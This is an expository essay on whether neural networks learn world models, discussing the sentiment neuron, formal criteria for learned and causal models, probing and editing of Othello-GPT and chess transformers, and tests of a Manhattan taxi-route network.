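This result doesn't show that the network can work equally well without the neuron. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron's value from the classifier's inputs, but the neuron was still active while the network processed the review. The other units may contain sentiment information partly because the neuron passes it to them at every step. Their experiment also measured how well a classifier sorts reviews, whereas the network's task is to predict characters. To test whether the network needs the neuron, researchers would have to disable it while the network processes text and measure how much worse the predictions become, especially at places like "definitely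 re". Neither paper reports this experiment. Li and colleagues mention the doubts in a footnote and call the results unclear.

In another test, Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence, and accuracy on the Stanford set fell from 91.8 to 52.2 per cent, about as good as guessing. On IMDB reviews, which are roughly ten times as long, one extra word did little harm, but ten lowered accuracy to 50.3 per cent. The classifier used the final state of all the units, which mostly reflects how a text ends. When the researchers instead averaged the states over the whole text, the extra words hardly affected accuracy.

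This fits Radford and colleagues' observation that the neuron follows *local* sentiment through the review. If a customer writes three paragraphs of praise and then complains about the packaging, the neuron may well end at a low value even though her opinion of the product hasn't changed.

Later language models seem to store sentiment in a similar way, though not necessarily in one unit. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, across a range of models, a single direction in activation space captures most of the sentiment, with positive at one end and negative at the other. A direction corresponds to a weighted sum of many units, and a single neuron is the special case where all the weights but one are zero. Changing the activations along the sentiment direction also changed the models' behaviour.

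### Two routes from a reviewer to a number

Li and colleagues describe a network and its surroundings with the following symbols.

| Symbol | General meaning | For the sentiment neuron |
|---|---|---|
| W | The world | Reviewers and their emotions |
| α | Observation, from W to X | Writing and collecting reviews |
| X | Input | The text so far |
| f₁ | First part of the network, from X to Z | Computing the internal state |
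| Z | Internal state | The activations |
| f₂ | Rest of the network, from Z to Y | Computing the prediction |
| Y | Output | Probabilities for the next character |
| M | The model | Sentiment |
| φ₁ | From W to M | A human's judgement of the sentiment |
| g | From Z to M | Reading one neuron |

The internal state Z contains a world model M if

φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α,

where the symbol ∘ chains functions together, starting with the one on the right. Suppose a woman's new kettle leaks and she is annoyed. On the right-hand side, α takes us from her annoyance to the words "Leaked all over the counter", f₁ takes us from the words to 4,096 numbers, and g picks out one of them, say −0.7. On the left-hand side, φ₁ goes directly from the annoyed woman to "negative". The equation holds if the two routes agree for every reviewer, or in practice for nearly all of them. This φ₁ does the same job as φ did for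 the robot vacuum, where it took the full state of a living room to one square on a floor plan.

Without further restrictions, every network would satisfy the equation, because we could pick any function g and define φ₁ as the right-hand side. So Li and colleagues require both functions to belong to classes of simple functions that the researcher chooses in advance.

The limit on g serves the same purpose as keeping a probe simple, and reading a single neuron is even stricter than the usual limit to linear functions. The limit on φ₁ stops M from being gibberish. For example, "reviewers whose text pushes unit 1,207 above 0.3" clearly defines a group of people, but no one would use that concept to describe the world. When the world is too messy to describe mathematically, Li and colleagues suggest that φ₁ should be "human-interpretable", meaning that a person could reasonably understand a description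 of it.

### When the input already contains the model

Even with simple functions, the equation can hold for uninteresting reasons. Li and colleagues therefore call a world model *learned* only if there is no simple function h_X of the input for which

h_X = g ∘ f₁.

If such a function exists, anyone could read the model directly from the input, and the network may have only passed it along. "Simple" should mean the same thing for g and h_X. If g reads a single unit, then h_X may read only a single position in the text. No single character reveals a writer's mood, so the neuron passes this test easily.

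The neuron passes partly because its input is a string of characters. If we describe the same reviews by how often each word and short phrase occurs, sentiment is much easier to extract. Radford and colleagues cite a classifier built on such phrases that scored 91.87 per cent on IMDB, just below the neuron's 92.30. On Yelp reviews of businesses, a linear classifier using the 500,000 most frequent phrases scored 95.64 per cent, slightly above their whole network's 95.22. These classifiers needed labelled reviews and far more weights than one threshold, so the comparison somewhat favours them. Still, the network may largely have learned to compute from characters something that a weighted count of phrases would also provide.

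Li and colleagues make a similar point about word co-occurrence. A table of how often each pair of words appears close together in a large body of text can be compressed into far fewer dimensions, and some directions in the compressed table correspond roughly to gender or to the relation between a country and its capital. A network that receives these counts as input has a rough linear model of society and geography before its training begins. Li and colleagues would therefore want further evidence before saying that language models learned the geography other researchers have found in them.

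Their second example comes from physics. In 1980, the mathematician Floris Takens proved that if a system's state has n variables and changes smoothly, then 2n + 1 successive readings of a single quantity usually contain a distorted but complete copy of the state. A pendulum's state has two variables, angle and speed, so five readings of the angle are enough. Suppose we train a network to predict the next angle from the last five and then find the pendulum's speed among its activations. This would be unimpressive because the difference between two successive readings already gives the approximate speed, and that subtraction is a linear function of the input.

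Takens's theorem guarantees that the copy is present, but the copy may be so bent that no linear function can read the original variables from it. If a network straightens the copy enough for a linear probe to work, it has learned something by Li and colleagues' definition, even though it has added no information.

Comparing h_X and g can also be misleading, because g could do better simply by having more weights to adjust. A linear function of 4,096 activations has 4,096 weights, while a linear function of a short text may have far fewer. Li and colleagues suggest replacing f₁ with a random function f_random that has the same inputs and the same number of outputs, then looking for a simple function g′ for which g′ ∘ f_random = g ∘ f₁. Their suggestion is based on John Hewitt and Percy Liang's 2019 work on control tasks for probes. If a probe of the random function works as well as the original,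 the original probe's success is no evidence that training produced anything.

As a control for the sentiment neuron, one could pass reviews through an untrained network of the same size and check whether any single unit separates favourable from unfavourable ones. Neither study reports this control. Donnelly and Roegiest's random sets of 100 units don't serve as one, because those units came from the trained network.

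### When the task demands the model

The same thing can happen at the other end of the network. A world model is *emergent* if there is no simple function h_Y of the output for which

h_Y ∘ f₂ = g.

This excludes a network trained to label reviews as favourable or unfavourable. It has to represent sentiment somewhere in order to produce the label, so finding sentiment inside it is no surprise. The network that Radford and colleagues trained outputs probabilities for the next character, and after "the ket" those are practically the same for a happy customer and an angry one. After "definitely re" they would differ, but such places are rare, and no fixed function of the output gives the sentiment throughout. The neuron is therefore emergent. (Many researchers use "emergent" for an ability that appears suddenly during training, which is a separate matter.)

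Most explicit world models will fail this condition, at least for the variables their designers care about. The predictor in the racing game outputs the next compressed picture, so anything that can be computed from that output with a linear function is part of the task.

### Whether the rest of the network uses it

A network can contain a learned, emergent model and never use it. To rule this out, Li and colleagues pick some aspect A of the output, such as its tone, and a function h_A that extracts A from Y. The model is *causal* if there is also a function φ₂ from M to A for which

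h_A ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g.

We can predict the tone of the output from the model's value. The aspect A must also vary between inputs. If A were the alphabet of the reviews, which is always Latin, we could "predict" it from a model of anything.

This equation is too easy to satisfy on ordinary inputs. Suppose the internal state has two numbers, z₁ and z₂, which both equal the sentiment of the text, and the rest of the network uses only z₂. If g reads z₁, the equation holds for every ordinary review, because the two numbers always agree. But if we set z₁ to 1 and z₂ to −1, the output is unfavourable while the model predicts a favourable one, so the equation fails. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing the equation on internal states that no ordinary input produces, which requires an intervention.

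The sentiment neuron passes, at least roughly, since holding it at 1 or −1 changed the tone of the text. But that experiment may overstate the neuron's direct influence. The network's output was fed back in as input, so once it had generated "a waste of time", every unit was responding to an unfavourable review. Later sentences could then have been unfavourable even without the neuron's direct influence. A stricter test would change the neuron's value for a single step partway through a human-written review, and compare the probabilities of "c" and "t" after "definitely re".

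A model is *causally complete* if it determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂ from M to Y. This excludes models that influence one aspect of the output while the rest of the internal state determines most of it. The neuron fails this test, because sentiment alone isn't enough to predict that "t" follows "the ket". Li and colleagues don't expect to find a complete world model in a system like ChatGPT, but think finding one may be possible in small networks that do artificial tasks, such as adding numbers and taking the remainder.

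Their last term, *local*, loosens the definition. A world model is local if the equations φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α and h_A ∘ f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g hold only when the state of the world is in a smaller set W′ ⊂ W. Researchers can then credit a general-purpose network with a model of one domain without claiming that the same internal variable means anything elsewhere. For the sentiment neuron, W′ is something like the writers of consumer reviews. The network learned from Amazon product reviews, and the neuron also worked well on film reviews. On Yelp reviews, a classifier using all the network's units improved little after about ten labelled examples. Radford and colleagues suggest that qualities such as hospitality and atmosphere matter in reviews of restaurants and shops but seldom come up in product reviews.

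### One concept and no relationships

Forrester's mental models had concepts and relationships. The sentiment neuron supplies one concept, and none of the conditions requires relationships, such as the robot's rule T for the effects of its moves. A reader of reviews has such rules, for example that praise followed by "but" usually leads to a complaint. The network must contain something similar to predict the text after "but", yet a network could pass every test above without it. Researchers can test whether a network meets this minimal definition, but many people would hesitate to call one tracked quantity a model of the world.

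Requiring φ₁ to be human-interpretable creates a different difficulty. Li and colleagues admit that nobody can list the functions that qualify, and that notions like "is grammatical" or "is socially toxic" are hard to define exactly. Human labellers can settle individual cases, but they may disagree, and they can only label concepts they already have. If someone in 1600 had found a network that tracked kinetic energy, no labeller could have said what the variable was, and the network would have failed the test. The same network would pass today, so whether a network contains a world model depends partly on what its examiners understand.

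### A lookup table for noughts and crosses

Li and colleagues particularly want to exclude systems such as a program that stores every possible sequence of moves in noughts and crosses next to the resulting board. The program would predict the board perfectly, but they think it unhelpful to say that it has a model of the game. A definition based only on behaviour can't separate this program from one that keeps track of the board, because the two always give the same answers. Li and colleagues look inside a system because arguments in this field are usually about how it works and whether its success will carry over to new situations.

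Their equation alone doesn't exclude the table, though. There are just under a million sequences of one to nine moves if we ignore that play stops when somebody wins. Suppose the program has one internal unit for each sequence and switches on the unit that matches the moves so far. A linear function can weight each unit separately, so we can choose weights that map each unit to the correct board. Then φ₁ = g ∘ f₁ ∘ α holds exactly.

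In noughts and crosses, the further conditions rule out the table. The board is a simple function of the list of moves, so the model isn't learned, and the program outputs the board, so the model isn't emergent. But if the game is one like Othello, where one move can flip several pieces, and the table gives the legal moves instead of the board, no linear function recovers the board from the moves played or from the legal moves. Switching on a different unit makes the program give the legal moves for a different board, so the model even looks causal.

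The table fails when we test the probe on sequences not used to fit it. Each sequence has its own unit with its own weights, so fitting the probe on half the sequences doesn't determine the weights for the other half. A probe of a network that computes the board should succeed on both halves. The table also fails the random control, because we could assign units to sequences at random and a linear probe would fit them equally well. The equation doesn't specify how to fit or check g, so much depends on how researchers do both.

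### Memorising and understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, rejects the lookup table for a different reason, which is that it compresses nothing. A hypothesis H about some data D captures a pattern only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L(H) is the length of the hypothesis in bits, L(D | H) is the length of whatever we still have to specify once we have the hypothesis, and L(D) is the length of a plain list of the data. The rules for placing marks in noughts and crosses take a few lines and generate every board. The table is the plain list, so it saves nothing.

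Compression is one part of what Freeborn calls systematic understanding, a notion that requires no consciousness and comes in degrees. A system understands a property of something if it contains an adequate model of that thing, the model tracks the property without memorising it, stable links connect the model's terms to the thing itself, and the system can use the model to derive the property. To check for memorisation, Freeborn proposes changing details that should not matter. The system's prediction should stay about the same:

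p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω)),

where S is the system, ω is the situation and π is the irrelevant change. Donnelly and Roegiest's added words come close to being a test of this kind, though it is debatable whether "Terrible" at the end of a single glowing sentence is irrelevant. A human reader might hesitate as well. The result for long reviews is more telling, because ten stray words outweighed a whole page of opinion.

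Freeborn also differs from Li and colleagues on probes. For Li and colleagues, a simple g is part of what it means for a network to contain a model. Freeborn accepts a probe fitted afterwards as evidence, but doesn't count what the probe does as the system's own ability unless the probe is part of the system in normal use. By that standard, the network on its own predicts characters, and the researchers classified the reviews with their threshold. If a shop installed the network together with the threshold to sort its incoming reviews, the combined system would be deriving sentiment itself, even though nothing inside the network had changed.

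Freeborn also argues that we should ask whether a language model understands language before asking whether this gives it any understanding of the world. The sentiment neuron shows why the order matters. Li and colleagues take it to model the reviewer's state of mind, but the people who labelled the Stanford sentences saw only the words. A paid reviewer who has never used the product can write a glowing review, and both the labeller and the neuron will classify it as positive. The tone of a review is a guide to its writer's feelings only as long as most reviewers mean what they write.

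### Correlation and structure

Nothing used the correspondence in the labelled warehouse. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues in *Exploited isomorphism and structural representation* (2014) that a correspondence can help determine what a system represents only if the system can use it. For that, the system's processing must respond to the relation among its internal states, and the corresponding relation in the world must matter to the task.

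Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for eagles, leopards and snakes. Listed in that order, the calls match the predators' usual height above the ground, from highest to lowest. But the monkeys respond to each call separately and don't compare calls, so this match is useless to them. They do use the correlation between a call and its predator. When they hear the eagle call, there is probably an eagle nearby.

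Shea also requires the match or correlation to help explain why the system succeeds, so an effect on the output is not enough. Imagine a neuron that tracks sentiment perfectly but whose only effect is to make the network predict more exclamation marks. If real reviewers used exclamation marks equally often in any mood, this would make the predictions worse. The neuron would still be causal by Li and colleagues' definition, with the number of exclamation marks as the aspect A, but its correlation with sentiment would not explain any success. The real neuron's effect on generated text shows that the network uses it. The neuron very likely helps with prediction, but nobody has measured by how much.

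Even if it does help, the neuron resembles the monkeys' calls more than a map. Its values do have an order, since 0.8 goes with a warmer review than 0.3. In *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, Shea (2023) calls a family of representations *organized* when similar internal states stand for similar things, such as when a neuron's firing rate stands for the number of items in view. He distinguishes this from structural representation, in which a relation between several internal parts stands for a relation between several things in the world. For example, a rat can use the connections between its place cells to work out a route because each cell stands for a different place. The sentiment neuron has only one value at a time, so it has no parts to relate to one another.

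## A network trained on Othello moves

An Othello board has 64 squares, and whether a move is legal depends on how the discs on several of them line up. A network that represents the board has to track many squares and how they relate, which a single sentiment neuron can't do. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, which they called Othello-GPT, on lists of Othello moves and found that its activations encoded the state of the board. Three of the researchers, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg, later wrote the criteria for world models that the sentiment neuron illustrated.

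### Sixty words and no board

In Othello, Black and White take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of its own colour. The trapped discs then flip to that colour. Li and colleagues label the rows A to H from top to bottom and the columns 1 to 8. The game starts with black discs on D4 and E5 and white discs on D5 and E4. Black moves first and might play C5, which traps the white disc on D5 between the black discs on C5 and E5 and flips it to black.

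The network received none of this information. Its input was a list of squares, each treated as one word in a vocabulary of 60, because nobody plays on the four central squares. Nothing in the input indicated that C5 is next to C6, that there are two colours, or that discs flip. Starting from random weights, the network learned to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Such games contain no strategy, so the best it could do was share the probability among the legal moves.

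In games held back from training, the network's top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. A copy trained on about 112,000 championship games between human players did worse, at 5.17 per cent. To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy without any of the games that open with C5, a quarter of the game tree, and its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. (Different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so this copy may have met some of the test positions by other routes, but it never received a board as input.)

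### A probe for each square

The researchers tested whether the network represented the board by running games through it and recording, after each move, the 512 activations of one layer and the true position. For each square, they fitted a probe to predict from the activations whether the square was black, white or empty. They tested the probes on positions not used for fitting, and repeated the procedure for all eight layers and for an untrained network with random weights. A probe that always predicts "empty" is wrong about 47 per cent of the time. The table gives the error rate for the best layer.

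| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| With one hidden layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The linear probes were disappointing. They did much better than 47 per cent, but so did linear probes of the untrained network. Even random weights preserve some information about the game so far, and a square outside the centre is occupied exactly when it appears in the list of moves.

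A probe with a hidden layer, which can combine activations in ways that a weighted sum can't, misclassified only 1.7 per cent of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified 25.4 per cent on the untrained network, so the network had evidently learned to represent the board, or something close to it, in its activations.

### Changing one disc

The network might not have used the board that the probe could read, so Li and colleagues tested this by editing the board. Suppose Black has opened with C5. White can reply with C4, C6 or E6. A researcher then changes the activations until the probe reads the disc on D5 as white instead of black, without changing the list of moves. On the edited board, C6 is no longer legal because it doesn't trap a black disc, while B5, D3 and F5 become legal. If the network uses the board, its predictions should change to B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. No real game can reach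 this position, because Black's first move always flips a disc and leaves White with only one.

The edit adjusts the activations at the latest move in small steps, each of which brings the probe's reading closer to the target. Editing a single layer is unlikely to be enough, because later layers also use the unedited activations at earlier moves and can partly restore the original board. The researchers got the best results by editing each of the last five layers in turn.

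To count errors on an edited board with N legal moves, the researchers take the network's N most probable moves and add the number of illegal moves among them to the number of legal moves missing from them. Across 1,000 edited boards that legal play can reach, the network averaged 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 when the researchers left its activations unchanged. Across 1,000 boards that legal play cannot reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. Each illegal move in the top N displaces a legal one and so counts as two errors, which means that 0.06 errors per board is about three wrong moves per hundred boards.

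### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, examined the same trained network and found why a simple weighted sum of its activations could not recover the discs' colours. The activations encode whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than directly encoding whether it is black or white.

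We can describe the same position in both ways. Suppose White answers Black's C5 with C6, which traps the black disc on D5 against the white disc on E4.

| Square | Colour after C5 | Owner after C5 (White to move) | Colour after C6 | Owner after C6 (Black to move) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | black | yours | black | mine |
| D4 | black | yours | black | mine |
| E5 | black | yours | black | mine |
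| E4 | white | mine | white | yours |
| D5 | black | yours | white | yours |
| C6 | empty | empty | white | yours |

The discs on C5, D4, E5 and E4 keep their colours but change owner labels, because it is now Black's turn. The disc on D5 changes colour but keeps its label, because it now belongs to White, who has just moved.

To see why a linear probe for colour fails here, let r be 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. A disc is black exactly when r and t are equal. A linear probe would need a sum ar + bt + c that is positive in the two cases where r and t are equal and negative in the two where they differ. Adding the two positive sums gives 2c > 0, and adding the two negative ones gives 2c < 0, so no such a, b and c exist. A probe with one hidden layer can compute whether r and t are equal.

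The probes' accuracies fit this explanation. A probe that could tell which squares were occupied, but guessed the colour at random, would be right about 76 per cent of the time (53 per cent for the empty squares plus half of the remaining 47). The best linear probe for colour that Nanda and colleagues tested was right 75.0 per cent of the time, so it probably detected little more than which squares were occupied. With the new labels, a linear probe was right 99.6 per cent of the time.

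Editing also became simpler. The researchers changed a square from "yours" to "mine" by adding a fixed direction to the activations at each layer, with no repeated adjustment. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 for this edit, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) rebuilt the linear probes and also reported nearly perfect edits.

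The network's labels, "mine" and "yours", suit the rules of Othello better than our "black" and "white". A move is legal if it traps "yours" between "mine", whichever colour is playing, whereas a rule in terms of black and white needs a separate version for each player. Spectators use colours because they are watching both players. Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. For example, if a network that computes gravity contained the square of the distance between two bodies, we could call this a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of the squared distance, which is the quantity in Newton's law.

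A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a network has no world model. If only linear probes are allowed, Othello-GPT fails the 2025 criteria of Li and colleagues when M is the colours of the discs but passes when M is their owners. The investigator has to guess the right concept first. Nanda and colleagues also found a linear direction for whether the latest move flipped a disc, a concept that few people would have listed in advance. When they subtracted this direction for a flipped disc, the network mostly predicted moves as though the disc had not flipped.

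### A bag of local rules

A person keeps track of an Othello game by updating the board after every move, which takes up to 60 steps, each depending on the one before. Othello-GPT has only eight layers. When it computes the board after move 40, each layer can use the activations at move 39 only from earlier layers, where the board for move 39 is still unfinished, so the network can't simply apply move 40 to a finished board.

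In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), jylin04, JackS and colleagues investigated what the network does instead. They describe a neuron in the second layer that follows a rule about four squares in a line. If the latest move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs" (the same as "yours" above). The rule makes sense if A4 has just trapped the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. But it checks only whether the squares are occupied, not who owns the discs, so the neuron sometimes fires when it shouldn't. Later layers correct these mistakes, but the network then takes longer to arrive at the right board. The rule does not carry over to the same arrangement elsewhere on the board.

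The network seems to find legal moves in a similarly piecemeal way. Each square has 15 to 18 patterns of discs that make a move there legal, for a total of 1,036. One pattern that permits F5, for example, is "yours" on E5 and "mine" on D5. jylin04 and colleagues found 610 neurons that each respond almost perfectly to a group of such patterns for one particular move. Disabling neurons of this kind in the middle layers lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5 per cent on average and hardly affected other moves. Other neurons respond mainly to the move number, which helps because corners are rarely playable early on. The researchers conclude that the network probably uses a collection of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains one compact algorithm.

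Nanda and colleagues had already found a sign that the network may not rely only on its representation of the board. From about move 30 onwards, it increasingly often got all the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it got the complete board right. Late in the game, a large share of the empty squares are legal moves, so a shortcut may work without the board. Yet editing the board representation still changed the predictions correctly in late positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit, so the network apparently uses the board as well as any shortcuts.

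### Implementation or contradiction?

The local rules are consistent with the claim that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation. The criteria require a simple map from activations to the board, but they don't restrict how the network computes those activations. One reader of the heuristics post pointed out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also becomes a long series of local checks when it runs. If those checks ran in parallel, the loop that generated them would no longer be visible.

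That reply is convincing for the second half of the computation, from board to legal moves. The 1,036 patterns are the rule of Othello written out separately for every square, so a network that detected all of them without error would follow the rule exactly. The reply is weaker for the first half, from moves to board. The A4 neuron's output is usually right, but a sum of such outputs may fail in positions where several exceptions occur together.

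Local rules could also explain the network's success on impossible boards. No training game contained such a board, but changing one disc leaves most small groups of squares in arrangements that do occur in real games. A network with a detector for each local pattern should therefore handle these boards well, so success on them does not prove that the network has learned the game in general.

Freeborn has a name for this condition, *fractured understanding*. A network may capture real regularities, but in fragments that are each reliable locally, instead of a few principles it can reuse everywhere, and often in variables that do not match ours. Othello-GPT fits both parts of the description. Its local rules explain how the network produces its world model, and they are also a reason to expect less from that model outside familiar games. (Whether the network would carry its board over to a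 new task is a separate question, which the researchers who studied planetary orbits also put to Othello networks.)

### From random Othello to human chess

The Othello results were clearest for random games. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the network trained on human games had too few of them, and turned to chess, where billions of games are available. Karvonen trained two transformers on 16 million games from the website Lichess, written as text such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3" and read one character at a time. The larger network had 50 million parameters and made legal moves 99.8 per cent of the time. In a sample of 100 games, each differed from every training game by the tenth turn.

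A linear probe classified each square as empty or as holding one of six kinds of piece for either side. With pieces labelled as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, it was right 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for an untrained network. Karvonen then chose a piece that the network was about to move, subtracted the direction for that piece from the activations, and sampled five new moves. The edit raised the share of moves that were legal on a board without that piece from 40.5 to 92.0 per cent. Without the edit, the illegal moves were typically ones that still moved the piece.

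An edit that only discouraged moves by the deleted piece could produce much of this improvement. But the edited network also sometimes moved another piece onto the deleted piece's square, which makes sense only if that square is empty. This is why the share of its moves that were legal on the original board fell from 99.9 to 85.4 per cent. However, the edit was not very precise and also made the positions of some other pieces harder to read.

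A network trained on human games also models the strength of the players, a hidden variable that random games lack. A linear probe could tell weak players from strong ones 90.5 per cent of the time, compared with 69.3 per cent for an untrained network. The network's estimate of skill affects its play. When games began with 20 random moves, it scored 16.7 per cent against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish. Adding a direction for high skill to its activations raised this to 43.2 per cent. Presumably the network had continued these games as weak players would, since its task was to predict moves, not to win.

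### Playing for an illegal move

A legal-move rate of 99.8 per cent is an average over ordinary games. Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, set a stricter standard. They call a network *sound* if its next move is legal after every possible legal game. One counterexample shows that a network is not sound, so they built opponents that search for one.

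They trained 24 chess transformers on six sets of games with four training objectives. In each test, the opponent plays White and makes only legal moves. The most effective opponent tries out each of its legal moves and chooses the one after which the network gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The table covers three networks trained in the usual way, to predict the next item in the game record. The last two columns give the share of 1,000 games in which the opponent forced a mistake.

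| Training games | Legal moves in ordinary games | Mistakes against random moves | Mistakes against the strongest opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | 96.3% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| 10 million random | 99.9% | 67.3% | 97.2% |
| 16 million human | 99.9% | 10.7% | 38–39% |

None of the 24 networks was sound. The one trained on human games did much better than the others in these tests, but the test games began with openings from its own training data. The strongest opponent succeeded against it in 66.7 per cent of games that opened with ten random moves by each player, and in 86.4 per cent of those that opened with 30 each. Balogh and Jelasity think that training on good play makes the network concentrate on a few sensible moves, which keep the game in familiar positions. It follows the rules much less reliably in unfamiliar ones.

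However, the table overstates how often the networks broke the rules of movement, because Balogh and Jelasity also count it as a mistake when a network predicts the end of a game that isn't over. For the network trained on 10 million random games, the strongest opponent forced an illegal move in 44.5 per cent of games, and false endings account for the rest of the 97.2 per cent. For the network trained on human games, random opposition produced illegal moves in only 4.9 per cent of games. About 70 per cent of those human games stop early, for instance because somebody resigns, so the network's false endings may reflect how people play more than ignorance of the rules. The random training games never stop early, so this can't explain the false endings predicted by the network trained on them. Even without false endings, illegal moves in 44.5 per cent of games are far more than one would expect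 from an average of 99.9 per cent legal moves.

### Whether the chess board has any effect

Balogh and Jelasity also dispute that the board readable by probes influences the networks' moves. In one test, an opponent chose moves to make the probe's reading of the board as wrong as possible. This should have caused many mistakes if the networks relied on that board, but against the network trained on human games it caused fewer than random moves did. Only 19.3 per cent of the illegal moves it did force would have been legal on the probe's mistaken board. Training the networks to report the board as well as the next move made the probes almost perfect but barely improved soundness. The changes to the activations that would most improve the board reading were also nearly at right angles to those that would most improve the prediction of the next move.

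This seems to conflict with the results of Karvonen's edits, perhaps because the two studies tested different places in the network. Balogh and Jelasity's probes read only the last layer, just before the final prediction, when a network may have finished using the board. Results from Karvonen's smaller network, which has eight layers, support this explanation. Editing only its fifth layer made 85.5 per cent of its moves legal on the changed board, compared with 42.5 per cent when only the last layer was edited and 41.0 per cent without any edit. Balogh and Jelasity's probes also used black and white as labels, which had given misleading results in the first Othello probes, but their probes still reached high accuracy.

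Their results are therefore good evidence that the networks do not always follow the rules of chess, but much weaker evidence that they do not use an internal board. To connect the two questions, someone could take a game in which the network is about to make an illegal move and examine the board represented in its middle layers. If a piece is in the wrong place there, and moving it to the right square stops the network from making the illegal move, then the network was using its board and the board was wrong. If the board is already correct, the error comes from how the network uses the board to choose a move.

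## A network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan

As with the chess networks, a network that gives directions in Manhattan may make illegal turns because its internal map is wrong or because it uses a correct map badly. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained the network and concluded in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that it was "very far from recovering" the street map. But Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the same network in *World Modeling in Transformers* and found a nearly complete map inside it. They attribute most of its illegal turns to moments when it loses track of where the taxi is.

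### Invented routes on real streets

Vafa and colleagues represented Manhattan as 4,580 intersections connected by 9,846 streets. Each route in their training data consists of the labels of an origin and a destination, followed by a list of compass directions chosen from eight possibilities, such as "north" and "south-west", and then an end marker. It contains no coordinates, distances or street names.

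The researchers had records of where taxi rides in early 2014 began and ended, but not of the streets the taxis took, so they had to generate the routes. One training set contains the shortest route for each ride, 2.9 million in all. Another contains 31 million "noisy" shortest routes, computed after adding random delays to the streets to simulate traffic. The largest contains 91 million random walks, which have very little to do with the taxi rides. Each walk starts at a random intersection and takes every turn at random, and the place where it stops is recorded as its destination.

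Vafa and colleagues trained a separate transformer on each set. For pairs of places absent from training, all three networks gave valid routes at least 96 per cent of the time. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97 per cent of pairs. Over 99 per cent of the networks' top predictions were legal turns, and a linear probe could recover the current intersection 91 to 99 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent in an untrained network. The networks succeeded by the standards that Li and colleagues applied to Othello-GPT.

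### Four intersections

Such tests can miss serious gaps. For example, suppose a town has only four intersections, A, B, C and D, at the corners of one block. Two-way streets join A to C and B to D, a one-way street leads east from C to D, and no street joins A to B.

| Intersection | Corner | Legal turns |
|---|---|---|
| A | north-west | south (to C) |
| B | north-east | south (to D) |
| C | south-west | north (to A), east (to D) |
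| D | south-east | north (to B) |

A network could give only legal directions here without representing which side of the block the car is on. For example, it could predict "south" after "north", and "north" after "south" or "east". This network would be sound by Balogh and Jelasity's definition, because its chosen move is legal after every legal route, even though it does not distinguish A from B.

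A and B both allow only "south" as the next turn, so telling them apart takes a test of at least two turns, such as "south, east", which is possible from A but not from B. The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, generalises this to systems with finitely many states in which each move leads to exactly one next state. In such a system, two histories lead to the same state exactly when they allow the same continuations, provided no state appears twice under different names. Any two different states therefore have a continuation that is legal from only one of them.

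That continuation may be long. Vafa and colleagues describe a version of Connect Four with seven columns, in which play continues until the board is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions without keeping any record of the board. A network that allowed exactly the legal moves after every possible history would have recovered the whole system, but a network can be nearly right about single moves and still be far from recovering it.

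Vafa and colleagues based two tests on the theorem. *Compression* tests whether a network treats two routes to the same place alike. In the small town, "north, south, east" and "east, north, south" both lead from C to D, so they must allow the same continuations. If the network gives "east" a probability of 5 per cent after one route and zero after the other, it fails. For Manhattan, the researchers generated 30 continuations after one route, and the pair failed if any turn in them had a probability below 1 per cent after the other route.

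*Distinction* measures whether a network distinguishes routes that end at different places, such as "north" (from C to A) and "east, north" (from C to B). Some continuations, like "south, east", are legal only from the first place. Recall is the share of these that the network allows after the first route but not after the second. Precision is the share of the continuations the network allows after only the first route that are in fact legal only from the first place. The network that alternates between the two rows of the town has a recall of zero.

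In Manhattan, a state includes both the current intersection and the destination, because a route may end only at its destination. There are about 21 million such combinations.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

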